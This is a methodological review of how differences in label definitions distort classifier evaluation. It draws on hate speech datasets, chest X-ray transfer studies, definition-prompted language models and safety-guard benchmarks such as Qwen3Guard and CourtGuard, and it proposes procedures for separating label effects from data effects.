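The "hateful" definition is Davidson's own, so the annotators and instructions changed but the written definition did not when the figure in the first row fell from 0.82 to 0.64. A researcher who compared only the original labels with the "offensive" ones would have found the same 18-point drop and might have attributed it to the change in definition.

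Models also did not always do best on data from their own source. Under the new toxicity labels, the classifier trained on Davidson's offensive tweets scored 0.72 on its own source and 0.83 on TRAC. Korre and colleagues present this as a surprise, but it also happened under the original labels, where the Kaggle classifier scored 0.81 on TRAC and 0.74 on Kaggle. Accuracy was mostly highest under the two broadest definitions, perhaps because broad categories are easier to apply. A broad definition may also make more texts positive, which favours a classifier that flags many texts.

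Korre (2025), in *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, reports a smaller study with a cleaner design, in which the items and annotators stayed the same and only the rule changed. Three people with legal or criminological training judged whether 100 hateful tweets were prosecutable under Greek, Italian and British law.

| Law | Prosecutable according to all three | Two | One | None | Average kappa |
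|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.42 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.43 |

By these counts, an average pair of experts disagreed on 32 tweets under Greek law and on 22 under each of the others. The share of "prosecutable" judgments was almost the same for every law, at 25%, 25% and 23%, but the laws differ in what they cover. Korre notes that the Italian law overlooks gender, so hateful tweets about women often fall outside it. Experts could therefore judge individual tweets differently under two laws even though the totals are similar. Comparing each expert's answers under the two laws would show how often this happened.

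### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

The debate over images and labels is most developed in radiology. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, found that models did much worse when trained on one public chest X-ray dataset and tested on another. They attributed this to domain shift, mainly differences between images from different equipment. A year later, Cohen and colleagues argued that the labels caused the drop instead.

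Cohen and colleagues used more than 200,000 X-rays from four large datasets and several smaller ones, and matched 18 labels by reading each dataset's descriptions. They then trained a model on each dataset and tested it on the others. Enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (edema) and fluid around the lungs (effusion) transferred best. The worst transfer was for "infiltration" between the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset and the Spanish dataset PadChest. Cohen and colleagues reason that if the images were the problem, it would be odd for more than half of the labels to transfer well while the rest varied so much.

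That is suggestive but not conclusive, because a change in images might not affect every finding equally. An enlarged heart is still visible after the images are shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, as they were here, but a small nodule may not be.

Some NIH images had been relabelled for other datasets, so the old and new labels could be compared directly. Agreement on positive labels was generally poor, with an F1 of only 10% for pneumonia. However, the new pneumonia labels came from a dataset in which radiologists had marked lung opacity, a cloudy area that can have other causes. Cohen and colleagues counted that label as both "lung opacity" and "pneumonia". The 10% is therefore a measure of agreement between two different concepts, and is partly a result of their own crosswalk. The original NIH labels were also extracted by software from radiologists' reports, while the new ones came from people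 looking at the images. For opacity, two sets of human labels agreed much better, with an F1 of 73%.

MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, includes labels from two programs run on the same reports. The programs disagreed on at most 0.6% of clear positive and negative labels, which Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that such programs are consistent with each other. A small percentage can still matter for rare findings. In the part of MIMIC-CXR that Cohen's team used, one program marked 972 fractures and the other 696, so the F1 between them can't exceed 0.83.

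The team's leave-one-dataset-out test doesn't separate the effect of images from the effect of labels either. Models scored higher when their training data included images from the test hospital, but a model trained on those images learns both what the hospital's images look like and how the hospital labels them.

Their most original test looks inside the model. They trained one network on five datasets with a separate output for each combination of dataset and label, 90 in all. The network turns an image into a list z of 1,024 numbers, and each output has its own list of weights w and computes

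p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−w·z</sup>)

If "pneumonia" means the same thing in two datasets, the network's two outputs for it can have the same weights. The team then added a penalty for the squared distance between the weights of outputs with the same name. The weights became similar for most labels, but not for "mass", "nodule", "lung lesion", "fibrosis" and "pleural thickening". For these labels, the network seems to need different outputs for the same features.

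Differing definitions are a plausible reason, especially since masses, nodules and lesions overlap. But the network can also use z to recognize the hospital, and different weights may then reflect how common a finding is there. Small numbers may also contribute, since one of the datasets has three positive images for "lung lesion" and six for "mass".

### Later tests of the claim that labels are to blame

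The best support comes from *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), which used radiologists' labels at both hospitals. It took eight models trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset and tested them on 420 relabelled NIH images. The average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.570 on Stanford's images and 0.578 on the NIH images, so the change of hospital did not reduce performance overall.

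The result covers only five findings, all of which transferred well or reasonably well in Cohen and colleagues' study. Large changes in opposite directions also partly offset each other in the average. The score for enlarged heart fell from 0.643 to 0.517, and the score for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) rose from 0.336 to 0.551. Radiologists' scores moved in the same directions, which suggests that the cases differed in difficulty. Also scoring the same predictions against the original NIH labels would have shown the effect of the labels directly.

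*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the view that labels are the main problem. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR have the same label set and labelling program, so a model should transfer well between them if that view is right. The table shows average AUCs over six labels for one of the paper's seven networks, DenseNet161.

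| Training data | Test data | Same labelling program | AUC on own test set | AUC on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Yes | 0.848 | 0.561 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | Yes | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| NIH | PadChest | No | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | NIH | No | 0.944 | 0.814 |

Transfer was worst between the two datasets that share a program. A separate network identified which of the four datasets an image came from almost perfectly, so the images clearly differ. Still, these drops look too large to be typical. An AUC of 0.501 is no better than guessing, yet the six labels included effusion and enlarged heart, which had transferred well in the earlier study. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, which compared MIMIC-CXR with X-rays of US veterans, found no domain shift except for a few labels such as "enlarged cardiomediastinum". Software and a radiologist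 also agreed least on that label in MIMIC-CXR, possibly because doctors are unsure how much enlargement matters.

Rafferty and Rajan also had two radiologists check 120 images from each of the two datasets. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. At least one radiologist rejected the labels of 70 CheXpert images, and for 64 of these the original report supported the radiologist. The labelling program had often misread a negation, for example by labelling a patient with pneumonia when the report said there was no sign of it. These are annotator errors, and better software could fix many of them. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, had doubted that better automatic labelling was the solution.

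Agreement was particularly low for "lung cancer", at 15% to 40%. The crosswalk may have contributed, because the study had renamed the label "lung lesion" to "lung cancer" on a radiologist's advice, and not every lung lesion is cancer.

The claim that labels matter is therefore better supported than the claim that images don't. Cohen and colleagues showed that labels conflict even when they share a name, but their "concept shift" includes software errors and mapping choices as well as differences in definition, and no study has measured how much each contributes. Organizers of newer benchmarks have begun to avoid the problem. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, for example, had each of its NIH test images reviewed independently.

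### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator with two datasets and a modest budget for annotation can separate the causes as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of items from each dataset, ignoring the existing labels. If positives are rare, oversample likely ones and weight the results accordingly.
2. Have annotators from one pool label every item under both guidelines, without knowing which dataset it came from. Give them the examples and context that the original annotators had.
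3. Have a second group repeat the labelling under each guideline to measure how often annotators disagree when the definition stays the same.
4. Cross-tabulate the labels under the two definitions.
5. Score the classifier under each definition, separately for each dataset. To get confidence intervals, resample the items many times and recompute the scores, keeping all labels of an item together.

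In an invented example, a classifier has an F1 of 0.87 on a toxicity dataset with a broad definition and 0.54 on a hate speech dataset with a narrow one. The evaluator samples 100 comments from each dataset.

| | Broad: positive | Broad: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow: positive** | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| **Narrow: negative** | 42 | 131 | 173 |
| **Total** | 67 | 133 | 200 |

The labels differ on 44 comments, or 22%, with a margin of error of 6 points. Most of these are insults that only the broad definition covers. The two comments that are positive only under the narrow definition may be politely worded attacks on a group, or they may be annotation errors.

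Suppose the second group disagrees with the first on 6% of comments under each guideline. Solving the earlier formula for d gives (0.22 − 0.06) / (1 − 2 × 0.06) = 0.18. The definitions themselves would then differ on about 18% of the comments. The classifier's F1 scores, with approximate 95% margins of error, are:

| Comments from | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity dataset | 0.87 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.18 |
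| Hate speech dataset | 0.77 ± 0.12 | 0.54 ± 0.18 |

In the original comparison, from the top left to the bottom right, F1 falls by 0.33. Under the broad definition, switching to the hate speech dataset's comments lowers F1 by 0.10, with a margin of error of 0.15, so the change of comments may make no difference. Switching to the narrow definition on those same comments lowers F1 by another 0.23, with a margin of error of 0.20. If the definition changes first, F1 drops by 0.35, and switching the comments then raises it by 0.02. The results differ because the effect of changing the definition depends on the mix of comments, so the evaluator should report the results for both orders.

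Whichever change is applied first, the new definition therefore explains most of the fall, but 200 comments allow only a rough estimate of its size. Halving the margins of error would take about 800 comments.

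## Language models that are given the definition in the prompt

A trained classifier keeps the definition it learned, but researchers can give a prompted language model a different definition for each dataset. Some guard models accept a written policy in the same way. In the 1,000-comment example, a single model could act as the narrow detector on one dataset and the broad detector on the other. Its scores would then be free of definitional mismatch if the model followed the written definition and the definition matched how the annotators had labeled the comments, but researchers can't assume either.

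### Adding detail to a hate speech definition

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots. They broke the definitions down into 14 conceptual elements in three layers.

| Layer | Elements |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Form of communication, target, problematic content, addressed attributes |
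| Extended | Fuller descriptions of the first three, and a list of attributes such as race and religion |
| Accessory | Consequences for society, consequences for individuals, exceptions, implicit hate speech, examples, references to laws |

The addressed attributes are the group characteristics that motivate an attack. Without this element, a definition covers offensive language in general, including the comment "You make me sick," which the element would exclude.

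The team combined the elements into 17 definitions, wording each element the same way every time, and tested them on three fairly small models. The test sets were HateCheck, the deliberately difficult examples in *Learning from the Worst*, and Measuring Hate Speech (MHS). Each contained 3,901 texts, 68% of them hateful, so class balance can't explain differences between them. The table shows macro-F1.

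| Test set | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Range over the 17 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3-8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 76.0–80.1 |
| HateCheck | Mistral-7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 73.9–81.7 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 74.4–76.3 |
| *Learning from the Worst* | Llama-3-8B | 72.1 | 73.9 | 71.8–74.2 |
| *Learning from the Worst* | Mistral-7B | 56.1 | 53.8 | 53.0–62.2 |
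| *Learning from the Worst* | Flan-T5-XL | 61.0 | 62.4 | 62.3–64.2 |
| MHS | Llama-3-8B | 75.9 | 74.2 | 69.1–74.7 |
| MHS | Mistral-7B | 79.1 | 77.1 | 75.6–78.2 |
| MHS | Flan-T5-XL | 74.2 | 74.8 | 74.3–75.5 |

Prompting with the dataset's own definition did not give the best score in any of the nine rows, and in five it gave a lower score than prompting with no definition. It should have given the best score in every row if the models had followed the definition and the definition had matched the labels.

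Adding detail to the definition had no consistent effect either. Among the simpler definitions, the correlation between length and score on HateCheck was −0.96 for Mistral and +0.62 for Flan-T5. Mistral improved mainly with accessory elements, such as the mention of implicit hate speech, while Flan-T5 improved with fuller descriptions of the basic elements. Llama-3 rarely improved with any added detail.

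Some of these changes probably reflect how readily a model flags any comment. One version of the definition excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. Compared with no definition, this version cut Mistral's error rate on harmless comments that resemble hate speech from 34.8% to 23.3%. But the error rate on implicitly hateful comments, which the exclusion doesn't mention, rose from 18.8% to 27.1%. Llama-3, by contrast, already flagged too many harmless comments, and definitions made it flag more.

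### The model's own notion of toxicity

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, examined whether this resistance comes from how a model already interprets a concept. They asked nine models to describe each concept in their own words and measured how similar the answers were to each dataset's definition, averaging the scores from six programs that compare the meaning of texts. They call this average definition-specific familiarity.

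Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, familiarity correlated with accuracy at 0.41 when the prompt contained no definition (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). This figure adjusts for average differences between datasets but not between models, so it may partly reflect stronger models being better at both describing and detecting toxicity. The correlation was 0.53 when the prompt included the definition and four examples, though it should have shrunk if the definition had replaced the model's own notion of toxicity.

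Giving the models the right definition in the prompt raised their average accuracy on five toxicity datasets from 80.3% to 82.0%. AUC, calculated from the models' stated confidence, rose by at most 0.011 for any model. The definition therefore seems to have changed how readily the models flagged comments more than how they ranked them by toxicity.

The researchers also swapped definitions between datasets. Narrow definitions, which cover only attacks on identity groups, made models flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad ones made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points, so the models were clearly responding to the text of the definitions. The next table shows the average accuracy of six of the models on each dataset, with the borrowed definition in brackets.

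| Dataset | No definition | Best borrowed definition | Worst borrowed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 90.1% | 89.1% (GameTox) | 80.8% (gaming chat) |
| GameTox | 90.2% | 90.9% (OLID) | 85.0% (Davidson) |
| OLID | 75.1% | 79.9% (general toxicity) | 74.3% (Davidson) |
| Fox News comments | 72.3% | 78.4% (Davidson) | 61.6% (gaming chat) |
| Kaggle | 70.5% | 77.4% (OLID) | 70.4% (gaming chat) |

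On four of the five datasets, at least one definition borrowed from another dataset did better than no definition. The paper also reports that the Fox News definition, applied to the other datasets, slightly outperformed the matching definitions (82.6% against 82.0%). But the 82.6% average leaves out the Fox News comments, which are harder to classify than most of the other datasets. With no definition, the six models averaged 79.6% on all five datasets and 81.5% on the four without Fox News, so the comparison favours the borrowed definition. Accuracy is also a weak measure for Davidson, because only 5.8% of its tweets are hate speech and a model that flagged nothing would score about 94% on a random sample.

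Models' individual decisions were hard to change. Further instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of the errors that models had made without them, but only 20.8% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%. The 34.8% figure pools results from matching definitions, examples and borrowed definitions, so it doesn't show how much the right definition can correct. A regression on six of the models gives a better idea, with the matching definition multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 1.08 on Kaggle's comments and by about 2.1 on Fox News comments. Those odds were 6.4 times as high when the model had already been right without further instructions.

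Confidence was also not a reliable sign of a wrong definition. It averaged 88.1% with the matching definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with borrowed ones. Casanova and colleagues point out that a model can assign high confidence to an answer under its instructions without having any information about whether those instructions are right.

A label's name can affect a model's answers even when the prompt defines the label. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, shuffled the definitions in three codebooks for political texts, so that one category's definition appeared under another's name. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B's answers matched the original label 55.8% of the time and the reassigned definition 10.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on the human labels made models follow the original pairing more often in all six cases. It made them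 follow the new definitions reliably more often in only one case, by two percentage points.

This is a harsh test, since a person who read that "march" means a riot might also suspect a misprint. Mishra and colleagues note that it doesn't test whether models can adopt a new boundary for a category. Still, the results suggest that renaming "hate speech" to "toxic" in a crosswalk may change a model's answers even if the definition stays the same.

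Examples in the prompt had more influence than definitions. When the examples kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 on the shuffled categories was about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. A model given examples from a merged dataset may therefore follow the definitions used in their source datasets, even when the prompt gives a different definition.

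Evaluators can run simpler checks before they have any labels. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) suggests giving a model a definition word for word and asking which label it belongs to. All the models in that study were also sensitive to the order of the categories in the codebook.

### Six definitions on the same conversations

Even a model that follows definitions well gives different answers when the definitions differ. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, under six definitions of each category. Four came from the published taxonomies of OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate and AEGIS. The fifth was a paragraph from Cisco, where Berlin and Swanda work. The sixth was what they call a constitution, a detailed rulebook with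 decision steps, exclusions and worked examples, which runs to over 300 lines for harassment.

This is double labelling with a model as the annotator. Human labels, made with the constitution, were a seventh source. Pairs of sources disagreed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and on 209 to 587 for non-violent crime, and harassment fell in between.

As with human annotators, these numbers should be compared with a baseline. The study gave all raters the same constitution and reports how often three models, or three people, failed to agree unanimously on whether a user had harmful intent. When three raters split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so the average disagreement rate between two raters is two thirds of the reported rate.

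| Disagreements per 1,000 conversations | Hate speech | Non-violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Between sources of labels | 3–20 | 209–587 |
| Between two models with the same constitution | 9 | 56 |
| Between two people with the same constitution | 15 | 201 |

For non-violent crime, changing the definition mattered far more than changing the model. For hate speech, changing the definition made no more difference than changing the rater while keeping the same definition, so there is no sign that the definitions conflict on these conversations.

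Berlin and Swanda attribute the contrast to the breadth of the categories. All the short definitions of hate speech refer to characteristics such as race, religion and disability, and one sentence is enough to state this. Non-violent crime covers very different acts, and each definition has its own list. AEGIS includes kidnapping and chemical weapons. OpenAI excludes advice that also refers to violence or obtaining a weapon. The constitution covers piracy, which none of the short definitions mentions. About 100 of the 392 conversations resemble the question "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" Two definitions that differed only on those conversations would disagree on about 255 per 1,000.

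Disagreement on hate speech may also be low because few HarmBench conversations are likely to count as hate speech under any definition, as the benchmark has no hate speech category. Two definitions can disagree only on conversations that at least one of them flags, so if each flagged 10 per 1,000, they would disagree on at most 20. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how the same definitions would compare on a hate speech dataset, where disputed cases are common.

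More detailed definitions made models more consistent. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47.2 of 1,000 conversations when given the one-paragraph definition and in 1.5 when given the constitution. The constitution's explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target, settle many cases. Under the constitution, models should also flag harassment only when every required element is unambiguously present, and models that flag fewer conversations have fewer chances to disagree. Consistent models can still apply a rule other than the intended one. The first version of the harassment constitution missed 65% of the HarmBench conversations that people had labelled as harassment, largely because it excluded political criticism of public figures and many of the requests were for defamatory stories about politicians.

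### When labels don't match the dataset's definition

A model that applied a dataset's definition perfectly could still score badly if the labels don't follow that definition. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, offer a way to check this with trained models, which learn from the labels and never see the definition. The procedure has three steps:

1. List what the definition includes, excludes and leaves open, such as which groups can be targets and whether stereotypes count.
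2. Train a model on the dataset and test it on simple sentences that each represent one of these aspects. The team used HateCheck with extra labels and added sentences about men, white people and merely offensive language.
3. Where the model does worse than the definition would suggest (they expected at least 80% accuracy), search the training data for the cause.

For five of six hate speech datasets, models trained on the data failed on several aspects that the definitions mention. The MHS definition allows men to be targets, but its models rarely recognized hatred of men. Of the 528 training texts that mention men, annotators had labelled 120 hateful, and they had labelled nearly identical insults differently. *Learning from the Worst* did best overall, but its models flagged attacks on white people, which its guidelines exclude. Many of its training texts containing "white" express white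 supremacy, and the models had probably learned to associate the word with hate. In the Waseem dataset, sexism should include attacks on trans people, but only two of the training tweets that mention trans people are labelled sexist.

Some of these failures may come from the test, because HateCheck's short, artificial sentences look little like tweets. A model could fail on them even if its training labels followed the definition perfectly, though the search of the training data makes this less likely in the cases above. Khurana and colleagues also found that transfer was no better between datasets with similar definitions than between datasets with dissimilar ones. Researchers who use definitions to choose which datasets to merge, or who put them in a prompt, are therefore relying on text that may describe the labels poorly.

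### Unwritten conventions and memorized data

One reason for the gap is that annotators learn rules that nobody writes down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for politicians' statements about European summits, with categories such as claiming credit and shifting blame. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Like the independent coders, a language model given the definition in its prompt has only the written rules.

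Tai and Li propose an audit to find the cause of a model's errors before trying to fix them. The audit identifies the categories with the most errors, and a researcher then reads five to ten affected texts for each error pattern. If the codebook clearly supports the human label, the model is at fault. If the codebook is vague or contradicts itself, it needs revising. If similar texts have different human labels, the labels are the problem.

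In a dataset of political violence in Pakistan, they found faults in both the codebook and the labels. The codebook counted any body with bullet wounds as an assassination, without requiring evidence that someone had singled out the victim. Clarifying this definition and the vague category "other" raised the F1 for "other" from 0.43 to 0.54 on new texts. The model also missed more than half of the government attacks on civilians. They changed nothing there because near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels, and no wording could have reproduced both.

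A definition that helps one model may not help another. In the summit data, a revision based on the errors of Google's Gemma raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Meta's Llama's by 0.029. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that codebooks revised by language models, with some expert input, worked better for models than one that experts had spent months revising. Such revisions can raise a score without improving the definition because, as Tai and Li point out, a higher F1 shows only that the new wording helps this model reproduce the existing labels. An evaluator who rewrites a definition for each dataset until the score stops rising is in effect fitting the model to the labels.

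A model may also have seen a dataset during training and could then reproduce the labels without using the definition. Melis and colleagues suspect this of Llama-3, which scored highest on HateCheck with no definition. Of their three models, Flan-T5 is the only one they are sure had not seen the test data, and the only one that every definition helped. This is weak evidence, because there are only three models and they differ in many other ways. Casanova and colleagues tested for memorization by asking models to continue texts from the datasets. Models that did this better were not more accurate, but the test detects memory of the texts and might miss memory of the labels.

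A more direct check is to run the model on the same items twice, once with the dataset's definition and once with a clearly different one, and see whether its answers change on the items that the two definitions label differently. A model that recalls labels or relies on its own notion of the concept will give much the same answers under both definitions.

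## Safety-filter benchmarks that follow different policies

Guard models mark the prompts or responses of a language model as safe or unsafe. Developers usually compare them by average F1 over several public benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, ranks guards by average F1 over seven of them. Each benchmark follows its own policy on what counts as unsafe, so a high average can mean that a guard detects harm well or that its policy matches those of most of the benchmarks.

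Annotators also judged different things in different benchmarks, as Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, describe.

| Benchmark | What the labels describe |
|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real conversations with a chatbot: whether they are toxic and, separately, whether the user tries to trick the chatbot |
| XSTest | Prompts in similar-looking pairs, one safe and one unsafe |
| BeaverTails | A question and its answer, judged together |
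| HarmBench | Whether a response contains a clear instance of the harmful behaviour requested |
| WildGuard | The prompt, the response, and whether the model refused, each with its own label |

If a user asks how to burgle a house and the chatbot refuses, the prompt is harmful, but BeaverTails would label the exchange safe. A safety filter that flags this example would be scored as correct on a benchmark of prompts but incorrect on BeaverTails.

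The average also favours strict guards where unsafe items are common. In the R-Judge audit by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini passed 97% of the safe records, but its F1 of 0.702 was only slightly above the 0.690 that a guard would get by flagging every record.

### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) addresses the conflict between policies with a guard model that adds a third class, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". The new class is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The table shows F1 on English prompts for the largest version (8 billion parameters) and for PolyGuard, the best competing guard.

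| Benchmark | Strict | Loose | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2* | 86.3* | 87.0 |

\* Calculated for this report from the published scores.

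Qwen3Guard's published average of 90.0 uses the better mode on each benchmark, which is loose for the first two and strict for the other five. The paper states this but gives no average for a fixed mode. With either mode fixed, Qwen3Guard averages slightly below PolyGuard instead of three points above it.

Even these fixed-mode averages depend on which benchmarks the developers included. Without Aegis, loose mode would average 88.0 and PolyGuard 86.5, but without ToxicChat, loose mode would average 86.9 and PolyGuard 89.6.

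There is a good case for choosing the mode for each benchmark. A company that deploys a guard has one policy and can set the mode to suit it, so a benchmark with permissive guidelines is a reasonable test of loose mode. The Qwen team also shows that other guards have the same difficulty. WildGuard, for example, fits Aegis well but flags too much on OpenAI Moderation. On the three benchmarks where the choice matters most, the modes differ by 12 to 15 points, so a small validation sample would probably have led to the same choices, and the 90.0 is unlikely to be due to chance.

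However, it is a lopsided comparison between guards because the competitors had only one setting. Choosing a threshold for each benchmark might raise their averages too. It would be fairer to choose every guard's setting using the benchmark's written policy or validation data.

The Qwen team trained the 4-billion-parameter version with and without the controversial class, and comparing the two shows where the gain comes from. The averages below are again calculated for this report from the scores on the seven prompt benchmarks.

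| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Two classes | 85.8 |
| Three classes, strict mode | 85.6 |
| Three classes, loose mode | 85.1 |
| Three classes, better mode per benchmark | 89.4 |

The whole gain comes from matching the mode to each benchmark, since the extra class doesn't raise the average in either fixed mode. This suggests that a guard with only two classes loses several points because the benchmarks follow different policies.

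Policies conflict less over responses than over prompts. On seven response benchmarks, Qwen3Guard's 8B model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, both above the 79.9 of WildGuard, the best competitor. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmark creators accept a borderline prompt because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others want to stop it before it reaches the chatbot. This disagreement doesn't apply to responses, because the chatbot has already answered.

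### What a strictness setting can't fix

The team identified controversial examples by looking for disagreement between models, not by comparing written policies. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with a larger share of safe examples and one with a larger share of unsafe examples. Each pair then labeled the other half, and the team labeled an example "controversial" if the two models disagreed. The class therefore contains items near the boundary that such models learn, which may not be the items on which two actual policies differ.

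A switch between strict and loose can also move items in only one direction. It works for nested policies, where everything unsafe under the loose policy is also unsafe under the strict one, but it can't reproduce the change in MLCommons' rules on election advice, which moved answers in both directions.

A switch also doesn't help when a policy covers a whole topic that others leave out. For its Chinese tests, the Qwen team included its own dataset on politically sensitive topics, a category in Qwen3Guard's policy. On its prompts, Qwen3Guard's 8B model scored 88.6 in strict mode, while the other guards scored between 5.7 and 48.3. Flagging every prompt would have scored 76, since 862 of the 1,412 are harmful, so the other guards let most of the harmful prompts through. They may follow policies that don't prohibit such content. Qwen3Guard's average lead over PolyGuard is 16.7 points across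 the three Chinese prompt benchmarks, but 4.9 points without this dataset.

Some guards score well on all their benchmarks, apparently with a single setting. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model averages 90.9 across its seven benchmarks and scores at least 83.5 on each. Either conflicts between those benchmarks affect few prompts, or the model can use a prompt's style to predict which policy applies, as in the earlier example of the two comment sites.

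### Relabelling under a common policy

Suleymanov and colleagues tried to measure how many labels would change under a common policy. Their system, CourtGuard, uses one language model to write an argument that a response breaks a written policy, another to write a defense of the response, and a third to give a verdict. The policies come from MLCommons and OpenAI. They ran it on 1,785 items from eight datasets and looked at cases where its verdict contradicted the dataset's label. They changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning.

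The auditors changed 14.67% of the labels in the BeaverTails sample (22 of 150) and 14.44% in the ToxicChat sample (39 of 270). Changes went in both directions. In BeaverTails, an answer that described foxglove as a garden plant and warned that it can be toxic went from unsafe to safe. In JailJudge, an answer recommending cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes went from safe to unsafe.

Suleymanov and colleagues then scored the same predictions against the new labels. The table shows accuracy before and after the audit.

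| System | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 → 0.89 | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.855 → 0.907 |
| Panel of Llama-70B judges | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.74 → 0.86 | 0.857 → 0.892 |
| WildGuard | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.66 → 0.77 | 0.840 → 0.879 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.755 → 0.784 |

Across all the data, the Llama panel was just ahead of CourtGuard before the audit, but CourtGuard led by 1.5 points afterwards. On BeaverTails, WildGuard's five-point lead over CourtGuard disappeared. The paper concludes that removing label noise increases CourtGuard's advantage over fixed guard models.

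### The bias of reviewing only disagreements

The team's method of choosing items for review favours CourtGuard. If the auditors review only items where a system disagrees with the label, every label they change turns one of that system's errors into a correct answer. They never review items where the label and the system are wrong in the same way.

Suppose two guards, A and B, each classify 900 of 1,000 items correctly, 100 labels are wrong, and all these errors are independent. Both guards score 82% against the labels. A's developers review the 180 items where A disagrees with the label and correct the 90 wrong labels they find. The other ten wrong labels remain because A made the same mistakes and so agrees with them. A now scores 91.0% and B scores 89.2%, although both classify 90% of the items correctly.

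CourtGuard's lead over the Llama panel after the audit is about that size, so it is weak evidence that CourtGuard is better. On ToxicChat, the audit changed 14.44% of the labels, which could raise accuracy by at most 14.44 points, and CourtGuard's accuracy rose by about 14.

The changes weren't arbitrary, though. All the other systems also became more accurate, and on BeaverTails the Llama panel gained as much as CourtGuard. If the new labels had reflected only CourtGuard's quirks, systems that weren't used to choose the items would probably have lost accuracy on them.

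The auditors also judged CourtGuard's reasoning instead of labelling the items from scratch, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. One of the changed HarmBench labels is debatable. A user asked where to find workshops that strip stolen cars, and the chatbot suggested contacting the police, the motor vehicle department and local junkyards. The auditors called this answer unsafe.

The flip rates are poor estimates of how often the policies differ. They omit changes on items where CourtGuard agreed with the label and changes on which the auditors split, but they include ordinary annotation errors. BeaverTails' annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe only 81.68% of the time, so some of its labels would probably have changed even under the original policy. Sampling items at random, whether or not CourtGuard agreed with the label, would have removed the selection bias.

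### Label noise or a different policy

Suleymanov and colleagues describe the changed labels in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They refer to "label noise" and a "corrected" ground truth, but also say the changes often reflect "different policy assumptions" and so don't imply that the original benchmark is wrong. An evaluator should replace a label only if it is an error, and otherwise report a score under each policy.

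Some ToxicChat items have an empty chatbot response, which is safe under the common policy because it can't help anyone do harm. The original label may correctly record a toxic message from the user, in which case the change reflects a difference in policy rather than label noise. The paper lists the reasons for changes in each dataset but doesn't count them, so the 14.44% can't be divided into errors and policy differences.

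Labelling under a common policy also favours models that are given that policy. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label 795 further responses under the MLCommons policy. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a guard model that takes its policy from the prompt, was given the same policy and reached an accuracy of 0.919 on these responses, compared with 0.885 for WildGuard. On the eight datasets with their original labels, WildGuard was more accurate, at 0.840 compared with 0.811. Suleymanov and colleagues say that GPT-OSS-Safeguard's strong result was to be expected because it had been given the policy used for labelling. However, the two comparisons also use different responses, so the labels may not account for the whole change.

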